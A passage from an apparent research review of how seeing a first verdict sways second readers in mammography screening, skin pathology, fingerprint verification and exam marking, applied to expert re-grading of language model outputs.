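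Cooper and colleagues' explanation is that the two programmes treat disagreements differently. In England, a second reader who copies a recall prevents a disagreement, so the woman usually skips arbitration and goes straight to further tests. If the unblinded readers had disagreed with recalls as often as the blinded ones did, about 2,200 more women would have gone to arbitration. The published counts imply that arbitrators decided against recall in up to three quarters of the disagreements at blinded readings. At that rate, they would have spared about 1,700 of these women a recall, or 0.23% of all the women in the unblinded group. The actual gap in recall was 0.20 percentage points, so copying on this scale is enough to explain it. But the difference between first readers probably accounts for some of the gap.

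The Dutch programme recalls every woman whom the first reader recalls, whatever the second reader decides, so the second reader affects the recall rate only through women the first reader did not recall. Dutch recall could therefore have fallen under unblinded reading only if second readers also copied decisions not to recall, or if first readers recalled fewer women in those months. The arbitration rule alone does not explain the difference between the countries, because if Dutch second readers had copied only recalls, as the English ones did, blinding would have left the Dutch recall rate unchanged.

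The Dutch team's counts suggest that second readers copied both kinds of decision. The recalls in a slightly smaller set of 84,927 screens from the same study divided as follows.

| | Blinded | Unblinded |
|---|---|---|
| Both readers wanted to recall | 622 | 842 |
| Only one reader wanted to recall | 830 | 346 |
| All recalls | 1,452 | 1,188 |

The two groups were nearly equal in size, so the counts are roughly comparable. Unblinded second readers disagreed with the first reader 346 times, compared with 830 times for blinded readers, a difference of 484. If first readers behaved the same in both conditions, about 220 of those 484 disagreements became joint recalls and about 264 became joint decisions not to recall. The overall copying share is 1 − 346/830, or nearly 0.6, ten times the pooled English figure.

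Part of that difference may come from the Dutch rule. A second reader who sees that the first has recalled a woman cannot change the outcome, so she has little reason to record a disagreement. If the first reader has not recalled the woman, the second reader may hesitate to do so, because her recall would send the woman to hospital without anyone else checking the decision. An English reader in the same position only sends the case to arbitration. This would explain why Dutch readers copied decisions not to recall and English readers did not, but neither team tested it.

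The Dutch figure may also be unusually high. In the earlier study, 57% of recalls came from disagreements with blinding and 29% without it. In Coolen and colleagues' study, from 2013 to 2015, the share was only 28%, even though every reader in the region was blinded. Something other than blinding had therefore changed how often readers disagreed, perhaps their growing experience with digital images. The alternating months protect the original comparison from such trends, but a copying share of 0.6 is a poor guide to what other readers would do.

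### What if the Dutch programme had used arbitration?

The Dutch team also tested the arbitration rule more directly. A third radiologist looked back at every disagreement in the 84,927 screens and decided whether to recall each woman. The first two readers' decisions stayed the same, so only the rule for handling disagreements changed.

| | Blinded | Unblinded |
|---|---|---|
| Recall rate, all disagreements recalled | 3.4% | 2.8% |
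| Recall rate, third reader decides | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Positive predictive value, all disagreements recalled | 22.3% | 23.2% |
| Positive predictive value, third reader decides | 31.2% | 27.5% |
| Sensitivity, all disagreements recalled | 83.2% | 76.0% |
| Sensitivity, third reader decides | 76.0% | 72.7% |

With arbitration, blinding no longer raised recall. The blinded rate was slightly lower, as in England, and the positive predictive value was higher. This supports Cooper and colleagues' explanation of why the direction differs, although their explanation also needs the point about copied decisions not to recall. The evidence is limited because the third reader's decisions had no consequences for the women, the difference between 2.2% and 2.3% is tiny, and the Dutch team did not test whether the blinded and unblinded results differed after arbitration.

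Arbitration can also undo the main benefit of blinding. In the projection, arbitration reduced the sensitivity of blinded reading to 76.0%, the same as unblinded reading without arbitration, though with fewer recalls. Third readers had dismissed some real cancers along with the false alarms. At consensus meetings in the Norwegian programme, readers also dismissed the mammograms of 117 women who later had interval cancers, 6.5% of the programme's interval cancers.

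Arbitrating only the doubtful cases may help. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues projected the effect of having third readers settle only disagreements about low-suspicion findings, which need more tests but seldom prove to be cancer. The projected recall rate fell, while cancer detection and sensitivity did not fall significantly.

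Which kind of verdict experts copy matters a great deal for a re-grading panel. A recall resembles a rater marking an output wrong, and a decision not to recall resembles a rater accepting it. If experts copied only rejections, as in England, they would still find the wrong outputs that a rater had accepted. The count of the rater's false positives would hardly change, although her false positive rate would fall slightly. If experts also copied acceptances, as the Dutch readers seem to have done, they would miss some of those false positives. The Dutch study is smaller but better controlled, so it would be unsafe to assume that experts ignore a rater's approval.

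### Do readers defer to more experienced colleagues?

A second reader might follow a verdict because of who gave it. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined this in 83,265 examinations by 11 readers in north-east Scotland. The second reader started out blinded but could choose to see the first reader's decision and identity. A third reader arbitrated disagreements.

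De Vries and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa for each of the 81 pairings of a first with a second reader. The average was 0.58, but pairs ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. Agreement was higher when the first reader had more years of experience than the second. The correlation between kappa and the second reader's lead in experience was −0.395, so differences in experience account for about 16% of the variation between pairs.

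Skill alone does not easily explain this pattern. If experienced readers made better decisions, and good readers tended to agree, agreement should also rise with the second reader's experience, but it fell. In addition, four of the ten readers whom de Vries and colleagues could test agreed with the same partners at different rates when reading first than when reading second. Deference would explain both findings, since only the second reader has a decision to defer to.

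But the researchers could not tell from the records who had chosen to look. Inexperienced readers may have looked more often, or they may have looked equally often but followed what they saw more readily. Some of the high agreement might have arisen without anyone looking, for example if less experienced readers had trained with the colleagues they later followed. The 81 pairs also came from the same 11 people, so they were not independent, and the statistical tests make the results look more certain than they are.

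Higher agreement was not associated with any significant change in recall rates, cancer detection or the share of arbitrated cases that the third reader recalled. It did reduce the third reader's workload, as a pair with a kappa of 0.8 sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to arbitration than a pair with a kappa of 0.4. If that reduction comes from copying, however, the second reader has done less checking.

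The lack of an effect on cancer detection is weak evidence that copying is harmless. The study had 712 cancers, an average of about nine per pair, and some pairs had read little more than 100 examinations. With so few cases per pair, detection rates vary a lot by chance. De Vries and colleagues also left out interval cancers because there were too few per pair to analyse, so they could not measure sensitivity, where the Dutch study had found its clearest effect. They acknowledge that agreement may be linked to outcomes.

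They also suggest that newly qualified readers could start as unblinded second readers to learn from colleagues. That may help the new reader, but her agreement would then be poor evidence that the first reader was right. A re-grading panel that wants to train new experts could show them earlier verdicts on practice items and keep those items out of the error counts.

### Alliterative error in the rest of radiology

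In a 1967 monograph on errors in diagnostic radiology, Smith called this problem "alliterative error". As Cooper and colleagues describe his account, a radiologist who reads the report of an earlier examination before forming an opinion tends to adopt the same position. The radiologist may then miss an abnormality that the first report missed, or make too much of the same harmless finding.

Smith's idea covers not only copying between two readers of one mammogram but also a single reader who looks at the image again and repeats the earlier mistake. A re-grading panel would face the same risk if it asked raters to check their own outputs with their first labels in view.

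Writers on radiology often list alliterative error as a source of mistakes, but Cooper and colleagues note that few studies have examined it. Evidence from screening cannot replace studies of CT, MRI and ordinary X-rays, because a screening reader makes one main decision about each woman, whether to recall her, and nearly all the women are healthy. The report on a CT scan may describe several organs, and a reviewer who reads it before viewing the scan learns where the original radiologist looked as well as what he concluded. The report might lead her to a finding she would have missed, or draw her attention away from the rest of the scan.

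In some ways, experts who re-grade language model outputs are more like a radiologist with a CT report than a screening reader. They often check long answers that can be wrong in several places, and they may see a rater's comments as well as the verdict. They also usually have more time. In screening, reading and reporting a digital mammogram takes 33 to 48 seconds on average, according to the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019). An expert with an hour for each answer may depend less on an earlier verdict, but the screening studies did not vary reading time, so they cannot confirm this.

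### What does current guidance ask for?

Cooper and colleagues recommend blinding the second reader in programmes that use arbitration, and the Dutch team recommended it in a programme without arbitration. Earlier European guidelines also advised blinding, but the European Commission's 2019 guidelines do not. They conditionally recommend double reading over single reading, with a consensus discussion or arbitration when readers disagree, and they count both blinded and unblinded reading as double reading. They mention blinding only as a suggestion for future research. De Vries and colleagues checked the guidelines in 2023 and still found no recommendation on blinding for routine screening.

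British services have left much of the choice about blinding to readers. In the English data, the first reader chose blinded or unblinded reading, and the second could change that choice. In Scotland, the second reader could look at the first reader's decision whenever they wished. The NHS Breast Screening Programme's radiology guidance, updated in September 2024, has no rule on blinding and refers staff to a separate document on image reading. In its 2016 guidance, Public Health England called arbitration of disagreements the gold standard and listed the experience arbitrators need, but did not ask services to hide the earlier decisions from them. In Scotland, arbitrators saw both readers' assessments.

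The screening measures in the European quality scheme include recall, cancer detection, interval cancers and sensitivity. They do not include how often the two readers disagree or whether the second reader saw the first decision, so they would not directly show whether second readers copy the first reader's decision.

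## Does seeing a first diagnosis make a second expert less accurate?

Seeing a colleague's diagnosis can lead an expert away from the correct one. Its effect on experts' average accuracy depends on how often the colleagues are right. The screening studies could not show how a second reader would have judged the same mammogram without seeing the first decision. A pathology trial came close to showing this, because the same experts judged the same biopsies twice. The biopsies came from melanocytic lesions, growths of the skin's pigment cells that range from ordinary moles to invasive melanoma.

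### A trial with conflicting diagnoses

Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, ran a randomised trial with 149 dermatopathologists, specialists who diagnose skin disease under the microscope. Each received slides from 18 of the study's 90 biopsies and assigned each biopsy a class from I (benign) to V (the thicker invasive melanomas). At least a year later, the researchers sent the same slides again. UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?* reports that the researchers did not tell the dermatopathologists they had seen these slides before. On the new forms, the researchers gave another dermatopathologist's diagnosis for a random subset of cases and stated that no earlier diagnosis was available for the rest. The two phases produced 5,322 interpretations.

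The diagnoses on the form were real, but Elmore and colleagues picked them to be either more or less severe, at random, than the reader's own diagnosis from the first phase. Experts often change their minds about a difficult slide without prompting, so the cases without a diagnosis were essential as a baseline. The researchers compared how often readers moved up a class after seeing a more severe diagnosis with how often they moved up after seeing none.

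Readers were 1.52 times as likely to raise the severity of their diagnosis if they had seen a more severe one (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73), and 1.38 times as likely to lower it if they had seen a less severe one (1.19 to 1.59). Elmore thought the upward effect was stronger because doctors fear missing something, but the intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

Knowing the first opinion swayed even readers whose own initial diagnosis had been correct. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* gives separate relative risks for readers whose initial diagnosis matched the reference diagnosis agreed on by a panel of three specialists and for readers whose initial diagnosis did not.

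| Diagnosis on the form | Reader's first diagnosis was correct | Reader's first diagnosis was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More severe (relative risk of moving up) | 1.96 (1.31 to 2.93) | 1.46 (1.27 to 1.68) |
| Less severe (relative risk of moving down) | 1.37 (1.14 to 1.64) | 1.32 (1.07 to 1.64) |

Any reader who moved away from a correct diagnosis became wrong, so the left-hand column measures harm directly. The relative risk of 1.96 does not mean that correct readers were easier to sway. Its interval is wide, and it can be high just because correct readers seldom move up on their own.

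For the same reason, a relative risk is not a copying share. Suppose readers who see no diagnosis move up on a share $c$ of cases. Readers who see a more severe diagnosis copy it on a share $a$ of cases, which always moves them up, and otherwise behave like the first group. They move up on $a + (1-a)c$ of cases, and dividing this by $c$ gives the relative risk $R$. Rearranged,

$$a = \frac{c(R-1)}{1-c}$$

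A relative risk of 1.52 would mean a copying share of 0.13 if $c$ were 20%, or 0.22 if $c$ were 30%. In both hypothetical cases, the experts would still judge most slides for themselves.

The trial may understate the influence of a first diagnosis. AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) reports two of the team's reasons: some readers may have kept notes from the first phase, and people may be harder to sway in a test than at work. But the biopsies were unusually difficult, and Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, suggested in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that this was why the effect was so large. Experts may copy less on easy items, but she points out that second opinions matter most in difficult cases.

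### The experts did not notice

Before the trial, 85% of participants said they preferred to receive the first diagnosis when giving a second opinion. None said that it greatly influenced them, according to Healio's *Second opinions often influenced by first diagnosis* (2022). Elmore and colleagues found similar shifts among participants who had said they were "not at all influenced". The estate agents in Tucson had also underrated the influence of the listing price. Researchers therefore cannot select a resistant panel by asking experts whether earlier verdicts sway them.

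Their working habits may help explain why they felt independent. Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022), in *Histopathological Diagnosis of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions*, asked 151 dermatopathologists when they usually read the first diagnosis. Only 11% read it before looking at the slides, while 77% read it after looking but before settling on their own diagnosis, and the remaining 11% waited until they had settled on one. The 77% have already formed an impression when they read the first diagnosis, and may not notice if it changes that impression.

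### What happens with ordinary first diagnoses?

Kerr and colleagues studied the more usual situation, in which first diagnoses are not selected to conflict with the second expert's. They used 100 biopsies, 20 from each class, and 4,510 interpretations by 225 dermatopathologists to compare single readers with two kinds of three-person panel. In the blinded panels, the readers worked independently. In the unblinded panels, the second reader saw the first diagnosis, and the third saw both earlier ones. The form described each earlier reader as an experienced specialist, so later readers may have deferred to that expertise as well as anchoring on the diagnosis. The panel's diagnosis was the class that at least two readers chose, or the middle class if all three differed.

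| | One reader | Three blinded readers | Three unblinded readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis matched the reference | 65.3% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three readers agreed | | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three readers differed | | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| All three agreed, among wrong panel diagnoses | | 19.0% | 29.9% |

Both kinds of panel were slightly more accurate than one reader, and seeing the earlier diagnoses made no clear difference to accuracy. The same was true for the 45 most challenging biopsies and for a simpler three-class scale. But unblinded readers agreed with one another more often, including when they were wrong.

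Kerr and colleagues did not assign readers to the two kinds of panel at random. The blinded panels consisted of 74 dermatopathologists from an earlier study, whose diagnoses also served as the first opinions in the unblinded panels. The 151 who gave the unblinded second and third opinions had slightly more experience. Most of them were probably also in the trial by Elmore and colleagues, since *Implementing the Melanocytic Pathology Assessment Tool and Hierarchy for Diagnosis* describes a study with 151 dermatopathologists in its first phase and 149 in its second. Those participants completed a short training exercise in the classification, which could have made their diagnoses more alike whether or not they saw earlier ones.

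### Why the two results are compatible

The trial and the panel study differ in which diagnoses the experts saw. In the trial, no one saw a diagnosis that confirmed their own, so a reader who had been right always saw a wrong one. In the panel study, the first diagnosis was right about 65% of the time, roughly as often as the second reader's own would have been. Copying a peer then corrects about as many errors as it introduces, so the accuracy of a single unblinded label, $ap + (1-a)q$, stays about the same for any copying share.

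A panel of three should still lose some accuracy, because copied opinions add nothing to a vote. We can use the copying model to estimate how much. From the counts for the blinded panels, any two independent readers chose the same class about 63% of the time. Suppose the second and third readers of an unblinded panel each copy an earlier diagnosis on 30% of cases. Both then copy on 9% of cases, only one copies on 42%, and neither copies on 49%. The panel is always unanimous if both copy, unanimous 63% of the time if one does, and unanimous 49.9% of the time if neither does. Overall, it is unanimous on 60% of cases. All three readers can differ only if neither copies, and they do so on 4.6% of all cases. Kerr and colleagues observed 59.8% and 4.6%, so a copying share of about 0.3 reproduces both figures.

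It does less well on accuracy. Whenever someone copies, two diagnoses match and decide the vote, so the panel is only as accurate as one reader. The model therefore predicts

$$0.51 \times 65.3\% + 0.49 \times 69.2\% = 67.2\%$$

which is two points below the blinded panels. The unblinded panels actually scored 69.9%, with a 95% interval from 68.0% to 71.7%. The gap could be chance, because the blinded panels' own figure is uncertain by about three points either way. The unblinded readers may also have been somewhat more skilled. Or they may have followed correct diagnoses more readily than wrong ones, since a correct diagnosis sends the reader back to features that really are on the slide. The last explanation would count in favour of showing experts the first diagnosis, but the study cannot separate it from the other two.

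None of this makes it safe to show a re-grader the rater's verdict. The readers in Kerr and colleagues' study saw their peers' opinions, but researchers hire expert re-graders because they expect them to be more accurate than the raters. A re-grader who copies a less accurate rater makes the labels worse, and copying any rater hides the errors that the panel is supposed to count.

### Unanimous and wrong

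Researchers often accept a label if all their experts agree and recheck only the items on which they disagree. In Kerr and colleagues' data, this method would have missed 50% more errors with unblinded panels than with blinded ones, although both made almost the same number of errors. Blinded panels got about 31 of every 100 diagnoses wrong. At least one reader dissented in 25 of those, and all three agreed in the other 6. Unblinded panels got about 30 wrong, with at least one dissenter in 21 and full agreement in 9.

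Unanimous diagnoses were still more reliable than split ones. About 12% of unanimous diagnoses were wrong with blinding and 15% without it, whereas split panels were wrong about half the time in both conditions. A researcher who applied the error rate of unanimous labels from blinded panels to unblinded ones would underestimate the errors somewhat, but much less than one who assumed that unanimous labels were always correct. Some of the unanimous errors were serious. One of the 100 biopsies was an invasive melanoma of the most severe class. Seven of the 16 unblinded panels that judged it placed it in class III or lower, meaning they did not consider it invasive, and two of those seven were unanimous.

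Third readers also rated their confidence 0.56 points higher on a six-point scale (95% interval 0.46 to 0.65) when they agreed with both earlier readers than when there was any disagreement. That is a fairly large difference, as nine in ten ratings were 4, 5 or 6. Kerr and colleagues warn that such agreement could give doctors unwarranted confidence in a wrong diagnosis. However, an easy slide makes readers both more likely to agree and more confident, so some of the difference would probably appear among blinded readers too, but the study compared confidence only within the unblinded panels. A re-grading panel therefore risks treating an expert's high confidence as separate evidence for a label when the earlier verdicts may have produced both the label and the confidence.

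Blinded experts can still make the same errors. *Assessment of Second-Opinion Strategies for Diagnoses of Cutaneous Melanocytic Lesions* (Piepkorn, Longton et al., 2019) combined independent diagnoses of 240 lesions by 187 pathologists, many without specialist training in skin. Adding a second opinion to every case, and a third if the first two differed, halved the share of diagnoses that were too severe, from 6.3% to 3.1%. But the share that were too mild stayed at about 42%, since a vote cannot correct an error that most of the pathologists make.

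### Do fingerprint examiners follow the first conclusion?

Fingerprint examiners compare a print from a crime scene with one from a known person. They conclude that the same finger made both (an identification), that different fingers made them (an exclusion), or that they cannot tell. A second examiner, who often knows the first examiner's conclusion, then checks it.

Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, gave 43 experts the same six comparisons. Fifteen received only the images. Twelve also received a worksheet with conclusions, supposedly by a competent examiner. The other sixteen were led to believe that the conclusions came from an internationally known expert in a real case, and also received a copy of an official report. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 86 medical students.

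The experts who saw the conclusions became more cautious. They were less willing to declare an identification, and they gave fewer definite answers and fewer wrong ones than the experts who saw only the images. The students were more inclined to follow a wrong conclusion. They made 46 errors and the experts 4, or about six times as many per person, since there were twice as many students. This is a rare case of experts becoming more careful after seeing a verdict. But the groups were small, there were only six comparisons, and an examiner who takes part in an experiment about verification may suspect a trap. Caution is also a drawback on a re-grading panel, because every "cannot tell" leaves an output without a gold label.

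In March 2004, the FBI Laboratory wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as the source of a fingerprint on a bag of detonators found near the scene of the Madrid train bombings. A verifier, the unit chief and, later, a court-appointed expert all agreed with the identification. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before the Spanish police matched the print to another man. An international panel of fingerprint experts concluded that knowledge of the first examiner's conclusion had "tainted" the later FBI examinations.

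In its more careful *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification*, the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence that the verification procedure had caused the error. The two men's prints were extraordinarily similar, with up to ten matching details, and could have misled independent examiners too. The verifier had waited for the original inked prints instead of relying on digital copies, which does not suggest that he simply approved the first verdict. But he declined to be interviewed and had left no notes. The unit chief admitted that his high regard for his two colleagues had biased his own review, although he was not the formal verifier and had not carried out a full examination.

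The inquiry also gave weight to the court-appointed expert, who was under no pressure to agree with FBI colleagues. But the FBI's verdict could still have influenced him. In a later talk, he recalled when "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification", so he knew the FBI's conclusion while he was making up his mind. The agreement of the four experts was much weaker evidence than four independent examinations would have been, because at least three of them had known an earlier answer.

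The laboratory's wider record was also suspicious. The unit chief had not had to settle any disputes between an examiner and a verifier since 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications in that time. As the Office of the Inspector General noted, first examiners may have been very careful because they knew that someone would check their work. Alternatively, the verifiers may have caught few of the examiners' errors. The same two explanations would fit an unblinded re-grading panel that hardly ever overturned a rater.

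### How much could a blinded verifier catch?

In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) tested 169 examiners who saw no earlier conclusions. On average, about 23 examiners compared each pair of prints. They made false identifications on 0.1% of the usable comparisons of prints from different people, and no two examiners made the same one, so an independent verifier would probably have caught any of them. The test pairs were difficult near-matches from an FBI database search, as Mayfield's print was, but probably few were as close. There were also too few false identifications to show how often two examiners would make the same one.

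Wrong exclusions were much more common, at 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger. A second examiner working independently would have repeated 19% of these errors. Examiners who unknowingly saw their own wrong exclusions again after some months repeated 30%. The samples differed somewhat, but the figures suggest that a new examiner catches more errors than the original examiner does on a second attempt. At the time of the Mayfield case, the FBI verified identifications but not exclusions.

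The FBI Laboratory has since introduced blind verification for some conclusions, according to *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The laboratory uses it mainly in cases where examiners reach a conclusion about only one print, which it considers the most prone to error. Blinded verifiers could infer the first conclusion if they received only identifications, so the laboratory also sends them exclusions and inconclusive results. Supervisors pick a verifier from a different team, who must not have overheard discussion of the case, and supply an unmarked photograph instead of the database's screen image. Examiners told the Office that they could not guess the first conclusion.

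The original proposal was to mix in decoy prints, but staff found these difficult and slow to prepare. Most identifications still go to a verifier who knows the first conclusion, although a supervisor now chooses the verifier, who must document a separate examination. By 2011, every examiner the inquiry interviewed could recall at least a few disagreements with a verifier. This is a change from the years without a recorded dispute, but it cannot be attributed to blinding alone, because the laboratory had also changed its rules on documentation, the choice of verifiers and the handling of disagreements.

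## How much closer do second marks come when the first marks are left on the script?

Exam boards often ask a second examiner to mark a script (a candidate's written answers) that a first examiner has already marked and annotated. This closely resembles re-grading a language model's answers, because both tasks involve judging prose against written criteria. Marks are also given on a fine scale, so they can reveal small shifts that a recall decision or a diagnosis would hide. Researchers can also turn an annotated script into a cleaned one by removing the first examiner's marks and comments.

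Roger Murphy published an early experiment in 1979. According to a summary by the exam board AQA, two senior examiners re-marked photocopies of 200 scripts, half annotated with the original marks and comments and half cleaned of them. *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015), a report by England's exams regulator, Ofqual, says the new marks differed from the original ones by an average of 2.74 marks on annotated scripts and 5.51 on cleaned scripts. The correlations with the original marks were 0.94 and 0.87. The average difference was therefore half as large on annotated scripts, but the two sets came from different candidates, and one may have been easier to mark.

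### Classical Greek and English

Vidal Rodeiro (2007) avoided that problem. She used 200 scripts from each of two GCSE exams, which pupils in England take at about 16: a Classical Greek paper on verse literature, with a maximum of 60 marks, and an English paper, with a maximum of 40. In each subject, two senior examiners each marked 100 cleaned scripts and 100 annotated ones. They then swapped scripts, with the conditions reversed, so the same people marked the same 200 scripts both ways. If a new mark differed from the original by more than 10% of the maximum, the principal examiner decided the final mark, which exam boards call reconciliation.

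| Senior examiners' marks compared with the original marks | Greek, cleaned | Greek, annotated | English, cleaned | English, annotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical marks | 17% | 50% | 3% | 36% |
| Average difference in marks | 1.97 | 0.67 | 5.64 | 1.84 |
| Correlation | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| Scripts needing reconciliation | 2.5% | 0% | 51.5% | 11.5% |

Examiners agreed much less in English, where they had to judge the quality of the writing, than in Greek, where the questions called for more specific answers. Two assistant examiners also marked cleaned scripts in each subject, and matched the original mark on 16% of the Greek scripts and 8% of the English ones.

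On cleaned scripts, the senior English examiners gave an average of 25.3 marks, compared with 22.1 from the original examiners. On annotated scripts their average was 22.7, so the gap shrank by about four fifths. Examiners marked five or six scripts an hour in both conditions, so they did not save time by relying on the earlier marks.

### Two anchoring figures from the same scripts

The copying and partial-adjustment models give very different results for the Greek scripts. Under copying, an examiner repeats the original mark on a share $a$ of scripts and matches it by coincidence on 17% of the rest. The share of identical marks is then

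$$0.50 = a + (1-a) \times 0.17$$

which gives a copying share of about 0.40. Under partial adjustment, every difference shrinks in proportion to the weight $w$ on the original mark. The average difference fell from 1.97 to 0.67, so

$$w = 1 - \frac{0.67}{1.97} \approx 0.66$$

The full distribution of differences shows which model fits better. Examiners award whole marks, so applying partial adjustment to this distribution requires rounding the results. For instance, a one-mark difference on a cleaned script shrinks to 0.34, which rounds to zero.

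| Difference from the original Greek mark | Predicted by copying | Predicted by partial adjustment | Observed on annotated scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 44.5% | 50% |
| One mark | 16.5% | 49% | 37.5% |
| Two marks or more | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.5% |

Copying matches the first row only because $a$ was estimated from that row, and it predicts far too many large differences. Partial adjustment fits better overall. Half of the marks were identical, but many of those could be small disagreements that rounding hid.

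In English, the same calculations give a copying share of 0.34 and a weight of 0.67, but neither model fits well alone. Partial adjustment predicts identical marks on only about 15% of scripts, when the actual figure was 36%, and copying predicts an average difference of 3.7 marks instead of the actual 1.84. Both figures fit a mixture in which examiners copy a quarter of the marks and give the original a weight of about 0.57 on the rest. The good fit is not surprising, because the mixture has two adjustable numbers and only two figures to match.

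A script's total also adds up the marks for several questions. If an examiner copied the first marks for some questions and judged the others afresh, many totals would differ slightly from the first ones, which would look like partial adjustment. The same could happen on a re-grading panel that scores answers on several criteria, so researchers should look at the separate scores as well as the total.

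In English, the visible marks also cut the number of scripts needing reconciliation from 103 to 23, a fall of 78%. The same experiment can therefore yield an anchoring effect of 0.34, 0.67 or 0.78, depending on whether researchers measure identical marks, average differences or large disagreements. A single figure means little unless they say how they calculated it. A panel that checks raters' scores should report all three measures, and the last matters most if only large disagreements lead to a further check.

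### How much does a sighted second mark add?

Fearnley (2005), in *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE*, tested whether averaging two examiners' marks would make results more reliable. He recruited 32 assistant examiners for GCSE English and another 32 for post-16 Business Studies. In each subject, 16 examiners marked scripts cleaned of earlier marks and comments, and the other 16 worked in pairs, where the second examiner saw the first one's marks and comments. One Business Studies pair was lost when an examiner dropped out. Everyone in a subject marked the same 100 scripts, and Fearnley compared their marks with those of a senior examiner who had also marked cleaned copies.

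On cleaned scripts, the average mark of two randomly paired examiners was closer to the senior examiner's mark than a single examiner's mark was, by 0.8 of a mark in English and 0.7 in Business Studies. On annotated scripts, the average was closer by 0.4 of a mark in English and no closer in Business Studies. The maximum marks were 54 and 55, so even the larger gains were small.

However, Fearnley had not paired the examiners of annotated scripts at random. He had tried to match examiners of similar consistency and to put severe markers with lenient ones. When he paired the examiners of cleaned scripts in the same way, the gain was 0.6 in both subjects. This comparison is fairer, and it narrows the gap in English to 0.2 of a mark.

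Fearnley also measured the gain on annotated scripts from a different starting point, the second examiner's mark, which may already have included some of the first examiner's judgement. In that case, averaging the two would add little, even if the final result was just as good. In English, the averages were about equally accurate, differing from the senior examiner's mark by 3.4 marks for annotated scripts and 3.3 for cleaned ones with the same kind of pairing.

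In Business Studies the averages were much worse for annotated scripts, 6.3 marks away compared with 4.5 for cleaned scripts. But the examiners who marked the annotated scripts were unusually lenient, giving an average of 28.2 marks, compared with 25.6 in the cleaned group and 22.8 from the senior examiner. Averaging two lenient marks does not remove the leniency, so copying may not be the main reason for the missing gain.

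Other results point more clearly to an influence from the first marks. In each subject, five of the eight pairs who worked from cleaned scripts differed significantly in their average mark. When the second examiner could see the first marks, only two of eight English pairs and one of seven Business Studies pairs did. A separate senior examiner in English saw two earlier sets of marks, and his own marks correlated with them at 0.92 and 0.96, compared with an average of 0.83 with the examiners in the annotated group. He was only one person, but his seniority evidently did not stop the earlier marks from influencing him.

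### Checking the first examiner

Exam boards also use second marks to check whether an examiner is accurate, just as researchers use expert panels to measure raters' errors. *A Review of the Literature on Marking Reliability* (Meadows and Billington, 2005) describes senior examiners re-marking samples with the original marks and comments in full view. It also cites an earlier researcher, Cresswell, who thought the re-mark should ideally be independent, done without knowledge of those marks and comments. But England's 2007 code of practice required second assessors to see the first assessor's annotations, as *Annotating to comprehend* (Johnson and Shaw, 2008) reports.

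Meadows (2006), in *The use of 'live' versus photocopied scripts in the first phase sample*, compared two ways of checking new marking. Each examiner sent a senior examiner five scripts they had been allocated, with their marks on them, and five photocopied scripts for which the exam board had already set the correct marks. In science subjects, the examiner and the senior examiner differed by an average of 8.5% of the maximum mark on the examiner's own scripts and 11.1% on the photocopies. In arts subjects, the figures were 22.3% and 30.4%. Meadows and Baird reported the same pattern at a conference in 2005.

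Visible marks may explain only part of this. On the photocopies, senior examiners had to apply marks fixed in advance, whereas on the other scripts they could accept any reasonable mark. The examiners had also chosen the other scripts themselves. In English Literature, one of the arts subjects, there was almost no difference overall. Ofqual reports that in a 2012 study by Billington, which compared similar methods, monitoring with the original marks visible appeared to overestimate examiners' accuracy.

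### Were the examiners swayed, or did they learn something?

As with other cues, closer agreement does not show whether the earlier marking swayed the examiners or gave them useful information. Vidal Rodeiro pointed out that the comments may have shown them features of an answer they would otherwise have missed. Garry, McCool and O'Neill, in *Are Moderators Moderate*, found that a moderator of politics exams changed the first marker's grade by less than the gap between two independent markers' grades. They concluded that independent marking was more objective and reliable, but the smaller difference alone does not show which grades were more accurate.

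Ofqual's own experiment gives some support to the idea that examiners learn from earlier marks and comments. In it, 32 senior examiners re-marked scripts from three exams. All the scripts had gone through a post-results review in 2014. In one condition, examiners reviewed the original marks and were told to change only those they could not justify. In another, they marked scripts cleaned of the earlier marks. In a third, two examiners marked cleaned scripts separately and then discussed their differences. Ofqual estimated each script's true score by averaging the independent marks on cleaned copies.

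The original marks were within two marks of the estimated true score for 74% of scripts, and the marks examiners agreed on in discussion were that close for 86%. Reviews with the original marks visible came second overall, ahead of single marks on cleaned scripts, even though each single mark had the advantage of being part of the average used as the true score. However, examiners had already reviewed many of the scripts with the original marks visible, and those marks may still have had some influence.

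Some examiners told Ofqual that the original marks helped them avoid missing things. Pairs of examiners who discussed their differences often found that they disagreed because one of them had missed something that deserved credit. But 17 of 31 examiners said that in ordinary reviews they mainly looked to confirm the original marks.

Reviewers, who could see the original marks, left 21% to 31% of them unchanged, depending on the exam, while examiners of cleaned scripts matched the original mark 12% to 23% of the time. The copying shares are 0.10 to 0.13, far below those in Vidal Rodeiro's study. Perhaps they are low because examiners look harder for errors when they know that someone has questioned the mark.

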